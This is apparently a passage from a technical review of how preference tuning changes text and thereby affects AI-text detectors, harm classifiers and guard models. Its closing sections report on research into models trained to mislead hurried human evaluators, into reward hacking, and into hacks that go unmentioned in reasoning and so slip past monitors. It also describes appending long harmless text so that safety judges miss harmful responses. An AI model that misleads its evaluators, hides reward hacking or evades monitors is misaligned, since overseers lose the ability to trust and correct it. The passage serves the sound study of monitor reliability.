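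The evidence for DPO is thinner. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, used 2,730 preference pairs to make a Llama 2 chat model more accurate when writing biographies. They counted a token as shifted if its rank had changed at all. Shifted tokens were almost three times as common in new biographies as in answers on other subjects. The model had already been post-trained, so this comparison isolates the effect of the added DPO. The result suggests that a narrow round of preference tuning mostly changes text similar to its training pairs, so a monitor tested only on other subjects could miss the change.

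These figures do not show that DPO changes more tokens than reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Yuan and colleagues give no overall share of shifted tokens in their text, and they measured ranks, while the Qwen team measured probabilities. Olmo 3 allows a rougher comparison within one model family. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model preserved 93% of its diversity, while DPO alone lowered the Instruct version's diversity by 23 points. But DPO started from a model whose diversity SFT had already reduced, and the effect of reinforcement learning varied by task. On grade-school mathematics, the Instruct version's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity, more than any other stage except SFT.

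Changing a small share of tokens can still produce very different text, because every later token depends on the earlier ones. The Qwen team showed this by swapping tokens between the base model and the trained model. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers gradually recovered the gains from training, and inserting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers reduced accuracy to the base level.

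Small changes also add up in the probability of a whole text. If tuning leaves 98% of the positions in a 500-token answer unchanged and doubles the probability of the chosen token at each of the other ten, the whole answer becomes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. Comparing the two models' probabilities would reveal this large difference, even though a monitor that checks individual words could detect almost nothing unusual.

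## Detectors of machine-written text

Most comparisons find that detectors catch more text from tuned models than from base models, but nearly all of them cover post-training as a whole. The evidence on preference tuning alone is limited, and it shows detection increasing in some cases and decreasing in others. The two main types of open detector respond to tuning for different reasons.

### How a likelihood detector reaches its score

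Fast-DetectGPT measures whether a passage uses more probable tokens than a language model would pick at random in the same places. The scoring model processes the passage once and gives a probability to every possible token at each position. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), which adapts the method to commercial models, the candidates after "President" are "Joe" at 0.37, "Biden" at 0.24, "Donald" at 0.11 and so on. The detector then draws alternative tokens from these probabilities, 10,000 at each position by default, always keeping the passage's own earlier words as the context. Finally, it compares the passage's total log probability, log p(x), with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the totals for the alternatives:

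score = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Subtracting μ corrects for how predictable the subject is. A simple passage full of stock phrases has a high log p(x), but its alternatives do too. Bao and colleagues point out that the numerator is the sum of two older detection scores, likelihood and entropy. On text from five base models, the average AUROC was 0.87 for likelihood alone, 0.50 for entropy alone, and 0.99 for Fast-DetectGPT.

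Suppose the scoring model always assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three candidate tokens. The table shows the average score of texts that use these tokens at different rates.

| Share of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 tokens in the text | Score at 100 tokens | Score at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 75%, 20%, 5% | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 50%, 35%, 15% | −2.2 | −4.4 |

Text sampled from the scoring model's own unaltered probabilities matches the top row, so its average score is zero, about the same as for human writing. A text scores well above zero only if it uses likely tokens more often than such sampling would. Generation settings that exclude unlikely tokens have this effect. Tuning can also raise the score, as in the middle row, by concentrating a model's output on tokens that the scoring model also ranks highly, but it lowers the score if it introduces words or formatting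 that are unlikely under the scoring model. Tuning usually reduces variety, so the score will probably rise, but this isn't guaranteed.

The score also depends on length. The gap between log p(x) and μ grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while σ grows only with the square root of that number. A text four times as long therefore gets twice the score, even if its word choices are no more machine-like. Tuned models that write longer answers become easier to detect for this reason alone.

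### How a trained classifier reaches its score

*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text instead of generating it. The classifier cuts the passage to 512 tokens and puts a special marker at the start. RoBERTa represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer with information from the rest of the passage. By the last layer, the marker's vector contains information about the whole text. A linear layer turns that vector into two scores, h for "human" and m for "machine", and the probability of machine authorship is 1/(1 + exp(h − m)). Training adjusts all of RoBERTa's weights (125 million or 355 million, depending on the version) to make the correct labels more probable.

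The classifier can use any difference between the two sets of training texts, including vocabulary, punctuation, layout and topic. Tuning can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on whether it makes text look more or less like the machine-written training examples. A classifier trained on chat-model output should become much more accurate when the generator is tuned, while one trained on base-model output should improve little or even become less accurate.

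### Base models and their chat versions

RAID is now mainly of historical interest because its newest generators date from 2023 and early 2024, but it is still one of the broadest comparisons of detectors. Dugan and colleagues set each detector's threshold to falsely flag 5% of human texts (one detector, ZeroGPT, could not reach a rate that low) and measured the share of machine-written texts it caught. Three of the generators, Mistral, MPT and Cohere, came in both a non-chat and a chat version. The chat version was easier to detect in 33 of 36 comparisons (twelve detectors for each of the three generators). The average share of texts caught was higher for the chat version than for the non-chat version of Mistral (78% versus 47%), MPT (61% versus 39%) and Cohere (71% versus 57%). The Cohere comparison is weaker evidence because its non-chat model, "command", was already built to follow instructions.

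The table gives the catch rates of five detectors. Binoculars, another likelihood detector, compares how improbable a passage is under one model with how improbable another model's predictions are under that same model. GPTZero is a commercial product.

| Detector | Mistral base | Mistral chat | MPT base | MPT chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base trained on GPT-2 output | 45.7% | 65.9% | 49.2% | 45.9% |
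| RoBERTa-base trained on ChatGPT output | 17.7% | 69.9% | 17.8% | 53.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 58.2% | 81.3% | 45.3% | 57.1% |
| Binoculars | 62.3% | 91.7% | 45.2% | 70.8% |
| GPTZero | 28.9% | 95.6% | 24.8% | 85.9% |

These results fit both predictions. The classifier trained on ChatGPT output gained 52 points on Mistral and 36 on MPT, while the one trained on GPT-2 output gained 20 points on Mistral and lost 3 on MPT. All three exceptions to the overall pattern involve MPT, and two of them come from the classifiers trained on GPT-2 output.

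Perplexity helps explain the likelihood detectors' gains. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so more predictable text has lower perplexity. Measured with the base model LLaMA 7B, human texts had an average perplexity of 9.1. Mistral's fell from 7.7 in the base version to 4.3 in the chat version, and MPT's fell from 14.0 to 7.1. The base version of MPT wrote less predictable text than people did, and Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars missed more than half of it. Length cannot explain the gains for these two models, because their chat versions wrote shorter texts than their base versions. The chat versions' texts were also less repetitive.

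Some of the difference between chat and base models in RAID could come from the prompts. Dugan and colleagues gave chat models an instruction, such as to write an abstract for a paper with a given title, and gave base models the opening of a document that would contain the abstract. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) removes this problem by having base and tuned models continue the same human-written openings. Detectors still flagged the tuned models' text more often, and its word sequences also matched a large text corpus less closely. The direction of the RAID result therefore does not depend on the prompts, although its size may.

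Olmo 3's published checkpoints should make it possible to see how each training stage affects detection. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) tested a detector on eight variants of the seven-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 97.33% for the base model and 100% for the variants with DPO or long reasoning. But the test had only 600 texts. If each variant supplied an equal share, the detector got 73 of 75 base-model texts right, and the difference is two texts. The scores are also so close to perfect that the test can barely measure an effect of tuning.

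Tuning is only one of several influences on detection. Using a surrogate scoring model, Bao and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.97 on text from five base models and 0.93 on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which are tuned but also far larger. In RAID, a repetition penalty, a common setting that makes a model less likely to reuse tokens, lowered detection accuracy by up to 38 points. That is more than the average gain from using the chat version of any of the three models, so changing this one setting could cancel the benefit of tuning.

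### Measuring preference tuning on its own

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, tested Llama-7B as a base model, after SFT and after RLHF with PPO. Comparing the SFT and PPO models isolates the effect of preference tuning. For question answering, they trained the model themselves on Stack Exchange data. For instruction following, they used models released by the AlpacaFarm project. The table gives the AUROC of two detectors.

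| Task | Detector | Base | SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following | GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Question answering | Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Question answering | GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

In Xu and Zubiaga's experiments, preference tuning raised the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT and GPTZero by 0.11 each on instruction following. On question answering, it lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC by 0.05 and GPTZero's by 0.10. Their conclusion that RLHF makes text easier to detect therefore holds for only one of the two tasks.

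Each figure comes from 100 human and 100 machine-written texts, so each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04 by a standard approximation. The overall rise from 0.68 to 0.91 is about five standard errors, too large to be chance. The rises from SFT to PPO are between two and three standard errors. On question answering, GPTZero's fall after PPO is about two standard errors. Fast-DetectGPT's fall is only about 1.4, which chance could explain.

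Length is a more serious problem. On instruction following, the SFT model's outputs averaged about three times the length of the base model's, and the PPO model's were longer still. When asked what soil suits a cactus, the base model answered in 6 words, the SFT model in 35 and the PPO model in 85. Xu and Zubiaga found that both detectors, especially GPTZero, generally do better on longer texts.

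A rough calculation suggests that extra length alone could account for the whole rise in AUROC. By the earlier formula for normal distributions, an AUROC of 0.68 corresponds to a distance of 0.66 standard deviations between the average human and machine scores. Tripling the length multiplies a Fast-DetectGPT score by √3, which increases the distance to 1.14 and the AUROC to 0.79, close to the 0.80 measured after SFT. If the growth from 35 to 85 words in the cactus example is typical, the same calculation gives about 0.91 after PPO, which also matches the measured value. However, the calculation assumes that the model's word choices are equally detectable at every stage, and one example is weak evidence of the average growth in length. To rule out length as the explanation, researchers would have to cut the texts from all three stages to the same length.

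Xu and Zubiaga also attribute easier detection to repetition, since the share of distinct word sequences fell from 0.42 in the base model to 0.24 after SFT and 0.18 after PPO. But longer texts naturally repeat more sequences, so this measure partly reflects length. In RAID, the chat versions were easier to detect even though their output was less repetitive.

The human texts for instruction following are another weakness. They are expert answers from PubMedQA, a biomedical dataset, while the model was answering everyday requests, so a detector could benefit from differences in subject as well as authorship. If the same human texts were used for all three stages, the mismatch cannot by itself explain the rise, but it makes the individual AUROC values hard to interpret. The question-answering comparison is fairer because the human texts came from Stack Exchange, like the questions, and there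 preference tuning made detection harder.

The training data may explain why the two tasks differ. AlpacaFarm's SFT responses came from an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and its preference labels came from language models imitating people. The Stack Exchange data consist of answers and votes by website users. Text should become easier to recognise as machine-written when a model learns to imitate another tuned model, and harder when it learns to imitate people. Xu and Zubiaga suggest exposure to machine-written text as a cause of the rise on instruction following. The explanation would fit Fast-DetectGPT's results on both tasks, but not GPTZero's rise from 0.71 to 0.82 after SFT on the Stack Exchange data. It remains a guess, because there are only two tasks and they also differ in subject, length and the presence of computer code.

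### Older classifiers and newer generators

Results that seem to show tuned models defeating detectors usually involve other changes besides tuning. In an early example, *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) collected texts from several generators and tested how well detectors transferred from one to another. The detectors did worst on BLOOMz, a 176-billion-parameter model. Depending on the source of the texts, GPTZero detected between 0% and 7.6% of BLOOMz's output, compared with 26% to 87% of ChatGPT's.

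Trained classifiers also often missed text from models they weren't trained on. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier based on ELECTRA, a relative of RoBERTa, to recognise scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT. It caught 99% of new ChatGPT abstracts but only 21% of BLOOMz's. When they trained it on BLOOMz's abstracts instead, it caught 97% of BLOOMz's and under 3% of ChatGPT's. A RoBERTa classifier transferred better. It caught 55% of BLOOMz's abstracts when trained on ChatGPT's, and nearly all of ChatGPT's when trained on BLOOMz's.

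BLOOMz is a fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning does not always make text easier to detect. Wang and colleagues suspect that BLOOMz writes differently because it was fine-tuned mainly on data for standard language-processing tasks. Classifiers transferred well between ChatGPT and Cohere's model, which suggests that similar training leaves similar traces. A classifier trained on ChatGPT answers from March 2023 also worked on a later version, detecting 99.8% of answers from that September. Wang and colleagues used a repetition penalty when generating abstracts with BLOOMz, which may have contributed to the failures on abstracts. But they list no such penalty for the other sources, where GPTZero also missed nearly all of BLOOMz's text.

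Shen and colleagues report a more striking failure by a RoBERTa classifier that OpenAI released in 2019. The classifier was trained on the output of GPT-2, a base model, and researchers still use it for comparison. Shen and colleagues tested it on four newer benchmarks without further training.

| Benchmark | Main content | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | Ten mixed domains, 27 generators | 0.73 | 19.7% |
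| IntelLabs | Peer reviews of scientific papers | 0.61 | 11.3% |
| MIRAGE | Five mixed domains, 17 generators | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| FAID | Academic writing | 0.46 | 1.1% |

On MIRAGE the detector did little better than guessing, and on FAID it ranked machine text as slightly more human than human text. Preference tuning may have contributed, since the detector was trained on text from a base model and many of the newer generators are tuned. However, Shen and colleagues did not compare the detector's performance on text from a base model and from its tuned version, so their table does not isolate the effect of tuning. The newer benchmarks also differ from the GPT-2 data in topic, in the size and family of the generators, and in their human texts, and FAID includes texts that people and models wrote together.

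Two of their other experiments show that changes unrelated to tuning can cause equally severe failures. They trained a new RoBERTa classifier on the IntelLabs peer reviews, with machine text from three recent tuned models. It scored an AUROC of 1.00 on IntelLabs but 0.53 on MAGE, which contains different texts.

The other experiment changed only the topic and kept the same generators. Shen and colleagues trained classifiers on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested them on the tenth. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the classifiers caught 59% of machine-written text on average, compared with 80% for a classifier trained on all ten domains. On the news domain XSum, the catch rate was 27%. AUROC fell much less, from 0.98 to 0.93.

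The classifiers also misclassified human writing with high confidence, giving 60% of the human texts from unseen domains at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. An operator who had chosen a threshold on familiar topics would therefore falsely flag many human texts. Tuning a generator cannot cause this failure, because the misclassified texts are all human-written. Shen and colleagues recovered part of the lost performance with a few labelled examples from the new domain.

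In *Alignment Imprint*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured higher AUROCs for the 2019 detector, between 0.72 and 0.85, on a different set of benchmarks, most of which also include tuned generators. Its low scores on FAID and MIRAGE therefore reflect those benchmarks more than tuned text in general.

### Using the change as a signal

Wu and colleagues turn the effect of tuning into a way to detect machine text. Their detector runs a passage through a base model and its tuned version, and takes the log density ratio:

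Δ(x) = log P_tuned(x) − log P_base(x)

They call this the alignment imprint, and derive what it should measure. They treat SFT as multiplying the base model's probabilities by exp(V(x)), where V is an unknown measure of how well a text fits the SFT examples. Preference tuning then multiplies the result by exp(R(x)/β), as in the exponential formula of the previous section. Taking logarithms gives

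Δ(x) = V(x) + R(x)/β − C

where C is a constant. A text gets a high Δ if it has the qualities that tuning favoured, and nobody needs to know the reward function to compute it. The ratio also cancels much of the effect of subject matter, because a rare name is unlikely under both models. But the cancellation is less exact than the equation suggests. In real training the constant depends on the prompt, which the derivation leaves out and a detector usually does not have.

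The full method, called LAPD, weights each token's contribution to Δ by −log P_tuned(token), which is large when the tuned model gives the token a low probability. Suppose tuning raises one token's probability from 0.6 to 0.9. Its log ratio is 0.41 and its weight is 0.11, so it adds 0.04 to the total. If tuning lowers another token's probability from 0.03 to 0.01, its log ratio is −1.10 and its weight is 4.6, so it subtracts 5.06. One unlikely token that tuning has made less likely can therefore outweigh more than a hundred predictable ones. LAPD then standardises the total as Fast-DetectGPT does, taking the alternatives from the base model's probabilities.

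The weighting may work because people use more of the surprising words that tuning discourages, and it gives those words more influence. Wu and colleagues instead present it as a remedy for noise where the model is uncertain, which seems less likely because the weights are largest for improbable tokens. The weighting contributes less than the standardisation. On a dataset of stories, weighting raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.958, and standardisation raised it further to 0.998. On news, the weighting made almost no difference.

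The paper also proves that, for long texts, a standardised version of Δ catches at least as much as Fast-DetectGPT, and that LAPD improves on it when the base and tuned models are similar. The proofs depend on three main assumptions:

- The base model gives human and machine text nearly the same average log probability per token.
- The tuned model gives machine text a higher average log probability than human text, and its log probabilities vary at least as much as the log ratio does.
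- The link between the log ratio and the tuned model's confidence is at least as strong in human text as in machine text.

The paper's own data cast doubt on the first assumption. If the base model could not distinguish the two kinds of text, its likelihood alone would have an AUROC of about 0.5. Wu and colleagues measured 0.70 on news, 0.89 on stories and 0.82 on scientific abstracts. The proofs may still describe a real tendency, but the evidence for LAPD has to come from experiments.

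In the main experiment, LAPD had an average AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.861 for the best earlier method. The paper describes this as a 46% improvement, meaning that LAPD closed 46% of the gap to a perfect score. However, LAPD used Llama 2 models, while the earlier methods used Falcon models. Wu and colleagues also ran all the methods with the same pair of Llama 2 models, which gives a fairer comparison.

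| Method | M4 | DetectRL, by generator | DetectRL, by domain | RAID | RealDet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.861 | 0.924 | 0.864 | 0.848 | 0.942 | 0.888 |
| Lastde++ | 0.867 | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.869 | 0.940 | 0.866 |
| Binoculars | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.883 | 0.853 | 0.946 | 0.897 |
| Δ alone | 0.705 | 0.931 | 0.962 | 0.813 | 0.869 | 0.856 |
| LAPD | 0.880 | 0.972 | 0.961 | 0.852 | 0.953 | 0.924 |

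When all methods use the same models, LAPD's lead over the best earlier method shrinks from 0.063 to 0.027, or about a quarter of that method's remaining distance to a perfect score. LAPD is still the best on average, but Lastde++ and Binoculars both beat it on RAID. Its advantage looks larger at strict thresholds. While wrongly flagging 0.5% of human texts, it caught 92% of passages from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 67% for Binoculars. But the earlier methods used Falcon models in that test, so some of this gap may again come from the choice of model.

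One pair of Llama 2 models could therefore detect text from three other companies' chatbots, which suggests that different developers' tuning changes text in similar ways. The two models must belong to the same family, though. When Wu and colleagues paired a base model from one family with a tuned model from another, the average AUROC of Δ fell from 0.86 to between 0.56 and 0.77. The log ratio then reflected differences in pretraining as well as tuning.

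The results for Δ alone also suggest that it detects tuning more than machine authorship in general. It did best on DetectRL, where the generators are mostly chat models, and worst on M4, which includes BLOOMz. The paper does not break these scores down by generator, so this is only a plausible reading. If it is right, a detector that relies on Δ will be weak against text from base models, which carries no trace of tuning. Δ also cannot show how much of the trace comes from preference tuning, because it combines the effects of SFT and preference tuning. Someone can also tune a model specifically to evade detectors, and results from ordinarily tuned models may not hold for such a model.

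## Classifiers that judge harm or misconduct from text

Detectors of machine-written text measure style, so changes in style affect them directly. A harm classifier has to judge what a response says or enables, but it can easily mistake style for substance. Preference tuning changes wording and harm by different amounts. A model may become polite while still giving dangerous instructions, or keep using alarming words in harmless answers. A classifier built on base-model or human text can misjudge both kinds of response.

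### How the classifiers learn

Toxicity classifiers grew out of comment moderation. Perspective learnt from online comments that annotators had marked as toxic, meaning roughly that they were rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) made a similar classifier by fine-tuning BERT on a public collection of comments to predict the share of annotators who had called each one toxic. Such a classifier learns to predict how readers react to online comments, and Welbl and colleagues point out that a language model's output lies outside that domain.

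A guard model is fine-tuned on labelled conversations to give a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", as its next token. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how to turn the verdict into a score. The operator exponentiates the guard's raw outputs (logits) for the two label words, then divides the result for "unsafe" by the sum of both results. If the logit for "unsafe" is two units higher than the logit for "safe", the score is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88.

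A model judge can be a general chat model with written instructions and no special training. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o, with a simple prompt, was very effective at catching reward hacking (earning reward by cheating) in coding tasks. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it is now typical for one frontier model to review another's actions and reasoning.

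### How a cue loses its meaning

Training rewards a classifier for using any feature that is more common in one class than in the other, even if the feature is unrelated to harm. Words for identities, such as "gay", are unusually common in toxic comments, so toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless text that contains them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges built on chat models give more weight to completeness, politeness and formatting than to factual correctness or safety.

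Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60% of the harmless responses to dangerous requests in a guard classifier's training data open with an apology, but only 3% of the harmful ones do. An apology is then 20 times as common among harmless responses, so a well-fitted classifier divides the odds of harm by 20 when it finds one. If tuning then makes the monitored model polite in everything it writes, 30% of its harmful responses might also open with an apology, while the harmless rate stays at 60%. The classifier should now divide the odds by only 2, but it still divides them by 20 and so underestimates the odds of harm.

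Based on the rest of its text, a response might have 10 to 1 odds of being harmful. With the apology included, the true odds are 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. The old classifier calculates odds of 1 to 2, or 33%, so it lets the response through at a threshold of 50%. The response is as harmful as before, but a meaning shift has made the apology weaker evidence of safety.

A classifier can also make the opposite error. A model that learns to explain its refusals will name the poison or weapon it is refusing to help with. If the classifier treats those names as signs of harm, it will raise more false alarms as the model gets safer.

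### Toxicity scores after detoxification

The experiments by Welbl and colleagues predate modern chat models and involve no preference tuning, but they show what can happen to a classifier's flags when a model becomes less toxic. The researchers used three methods on a base model with 1.4 billion parameters:

- They removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data, keeping only 22% of the documents at the strictest setting.
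- They generated up to four continuations of each prompt and chose one with a low toxicity score. Their BERT classifier did the choosing, so that Perspective would not be grading its own selections.
- They steered the model's internal representations away from toxicity as it wrote.

With all three methods combined, the share of non-toxic prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations had a Perspective score above 0.5 fell from 44% to 1%. For toxic prompts, the share fell from 87% to 8%.

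Welbl and colleagues then had people rate 300 continuations from each version of the model, oversampling those with high Perspective scores. The average human ratings fell largely in step with the average Perspective scores, so Perspective still ranked the versions roughly correctly. But its flags on individual continuations had become unreliable. After the strongest measures, people judged most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless.

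The prevalence arithmetic from the first section could explain much of this result without any change in Perspective's error rates, so the result does not show that detoxification made Perspective raise more false alarms. Only 1% of non-toxic prompts led to even one high score in 25 attempts, so at most 1% of all those continuations had high scores. False alarms were therefore rare, but they made up most of the flags because toxic text had become even rarer.

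Surface cues such as word choice and dialect also affected the scores. In the version with the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". With tweets as prompts, this version produced at least one high-scoring continuation for 22% of tweets in African-American English and 14% of tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters found no such gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average toxicity ratings were 0.02 for the African-American English group and 0.04 for the white-aligned group, with standard errors about as large as the averages.

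A model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts real text, is a poor warning sign for side effects like these, even when the shift in text matters to a harm classifier. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter can do great damage without raising the loss much. If a filter lets every possible text through with a probability of at least ε, the filtered model gives each text at least ε times its old probability, so the text's log probability falls by at most −ln ε. Over n tokens, the loss per token rises by at most (−ln ε)/n. For example, a filter that blocked each text about female actors 99% of the time would raise the loss on a 100-token text about one of them by less than 0.05 nats per token.

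### The same harm in a different style

Measuring the effect of style alone requires changing the style while keeping the harm constant. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 model responses, half of them harmful, from a standard benchmark for safety judges. Another language model rewrote each response as a bulleted list, in the tone of a news report and as a story. New human labels for the rewritten texts matched the original labels in at least 99% of cases.

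The table shows how often four open safety judges missed harmful responses. The last column gives the share of harmless responses they flagged as harmful. Each group has only 50 responses, so one response changes a rate by two percentage points.

| Judge | Missed, original | Missed, bullet points | Missed, news | Missed, story | False alarms, original to story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% to 14% |
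| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% to 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% to 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% to 6% |

When the text became a story, three judges missed more harm and also raised fewer false alarms. This would happen if the scores of harmful and harmless responses both moved towards "safe". The normal curves from the first section show roughly how much a new threshold could help. For ShieldGemma, the estimated distance between harmful and harmless scores hardly changes, from 1.3 to 1.2 standard deviations, so a misplaced threshold would explain nearly all its extra misses. The distance falls further for the HarmBench classifier (1.9 to 1.4) and WildGuard (3.2 to 2.7), which suggests that they also became worse at ranking harmful responses above harmless ones. With so few responses, though, chance could explain these falls.

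Eiras and colleagues show that style alone can make a judge miss harmful responses, but the style that did so was storytelling, which preference tuning does not usually produce. Preference tuning does add bullet points, but these changed no judge's miss rate by more than one response. Their results therefore give no reason to think that the formatting of tuned models makes judges miss harm.

Length may be a bigger problem. In a separate test, Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless answer to the end of each response. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original texts, missed all 50 harmful responses. The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose from 12% to as much as 94% as the added text grew longer, while ShieldGemma's fell from 50% to 28%. This was a deliberate attack on the judges, but tuned models also tend to write longer answers that cover more points. Judges could therefore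 also miss a short harmful passage inside a long, helpful answer, though less often than in this test.

### One guard, several response models

Guard models also perform differently depending on which model wrote the response. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on a range of benchmarks and compared their F1 and expected calibration error (ECE) on responses from ten models. F1 combines the share of harmful responses a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100%. ECE measures how far a guard's confidence is from its accuracy. To calculate it, the researchers group verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A guard that is always 95% confident but right 75% of the time has an ECE of 20%.

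| Guard | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4% (Llama 2) | 74.6% (Koala) | 10.5% (Llama 2) | 49.4% (Solar) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0% (Llama 2) | 91.2% (Starling) | 17.1% (Qwen) | 36.5% (Koala) |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 31.2% (Llama 2) | 89.3% (Zephyr) | 22.2% (Solar) | 40.8% (Llama 2) |
| MD-Judge | 55.6% (Llama 2) | 92.6% (Zephyr) | 14.4% (Qwen) | 26.2% (Koala) |

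At least seven of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on Llama 2's responses. Llama 2's style might be hard to judge, but F1 also depends on what share of the responses are harmful. A guard that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 90% when half the responses are harmful, but 64% when a tenth are. The chat version of Llama 2 had heavy safety training and probably complied with fewer harmful requests than the other models, which could account for a good part of the gap.

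The calibration errors are harder to explain away. Liu and colleagues found that guards tend to be overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with at least 90% confidence. The size of the error varied widely depending on which model wrote the response. An operator who sets a threshold by treating a guard's score as a probability could therefore be roughly right for one model and badly wrong for another. The ranking of response models by calibration error also differs between guards. On Llama 2's responses, the original Llama Guard had its smallest error and Aegis-Guard-D had its largest.

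One pair of models comes close to isolating the effect of preference tuning. Starling's developers applied reinforcement learning from AI feedback to a version of OpenChat, which already followed instructions. Of the eight guards whose scores on both models are easy to compare, seven had a higher F1 on Starling's responses than on OpenChat's, and six had a larger calibration error. Llama Guard 2's F1, for example, rose from 70% to 82%, and its calibration error rose from 28.5% to 37.0%. Starling's harmful answers may have been easier to recognise, or Starling may have given more of them. The OpenChat version tested may also differ from the one Starling was built on, so this comparison is only suggestive.

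The most direct comparison would run one classifier on matched outputs from a base model and its tuned version, then check both sets of results against human labels. None of these studies does this. Karouzos and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on both kinds of output in their experiments on preference tuning across domains, but they used the results to measure the models' safety. If the tool misses more harm in fluent, well-organised answers, some of the improvement they recorded comes from the tool's errors rather than from safer models. Measuring how much would require human labels for the outputs at each stage.

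### Training that works against the judge

The clearest evidence about preference tuning itself comes from human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models after SFT with the same models after reinforcement learning, which isolates the effect of the second stage. One model, built on Llama 2 7B, chose between two answers to questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The other, built on DeepSeek-Coder 7B, wrote programs.

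The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One was trained on people's evaluations of arguments for this type of task, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. For programming, they used unit tests instead of preferences. They rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available, to imitate evaluators who had checked programs with a few easy cases.

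Evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version had written each answer. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten minutes for each program. The rates at which they accepted wrong answers come only from questions that both versions got wrong, so the two versions are compared on the same questions.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
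|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the models' accuracy barely improved. Wen and colleagues call the last column a false positive rate because they count approval as the positive verdict. For a monitor meant to flag wrong answers, it is the miss rate. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

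Accuracy barely changed, so a different error rate cannot explain these results. What changed were the cues evaluators used to spot errors. Before reinforcement learning, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, which evaluators could use to catch them. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs less often contained the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were also harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. A coherent argument or a passed test was therefore weaker evidence that the answer was right.

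Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore comes from rewarding what looks right to a hurried judge, not from reinforcement learning itself. Evaluators with more time might have done better, and a model judge might detect different errors. But many automated judges are trained on human labels, and labels collected under similar time pressure would contain the same mistakes.

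Training can also remove evidence from the reasoning that a judge reads. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on this. Google analysed a small, non-production training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning, so the figures show the effect of that pressure, not of preference tuning. Over the course of training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while the features of solutions that go with it became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the problem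 was getting worse.

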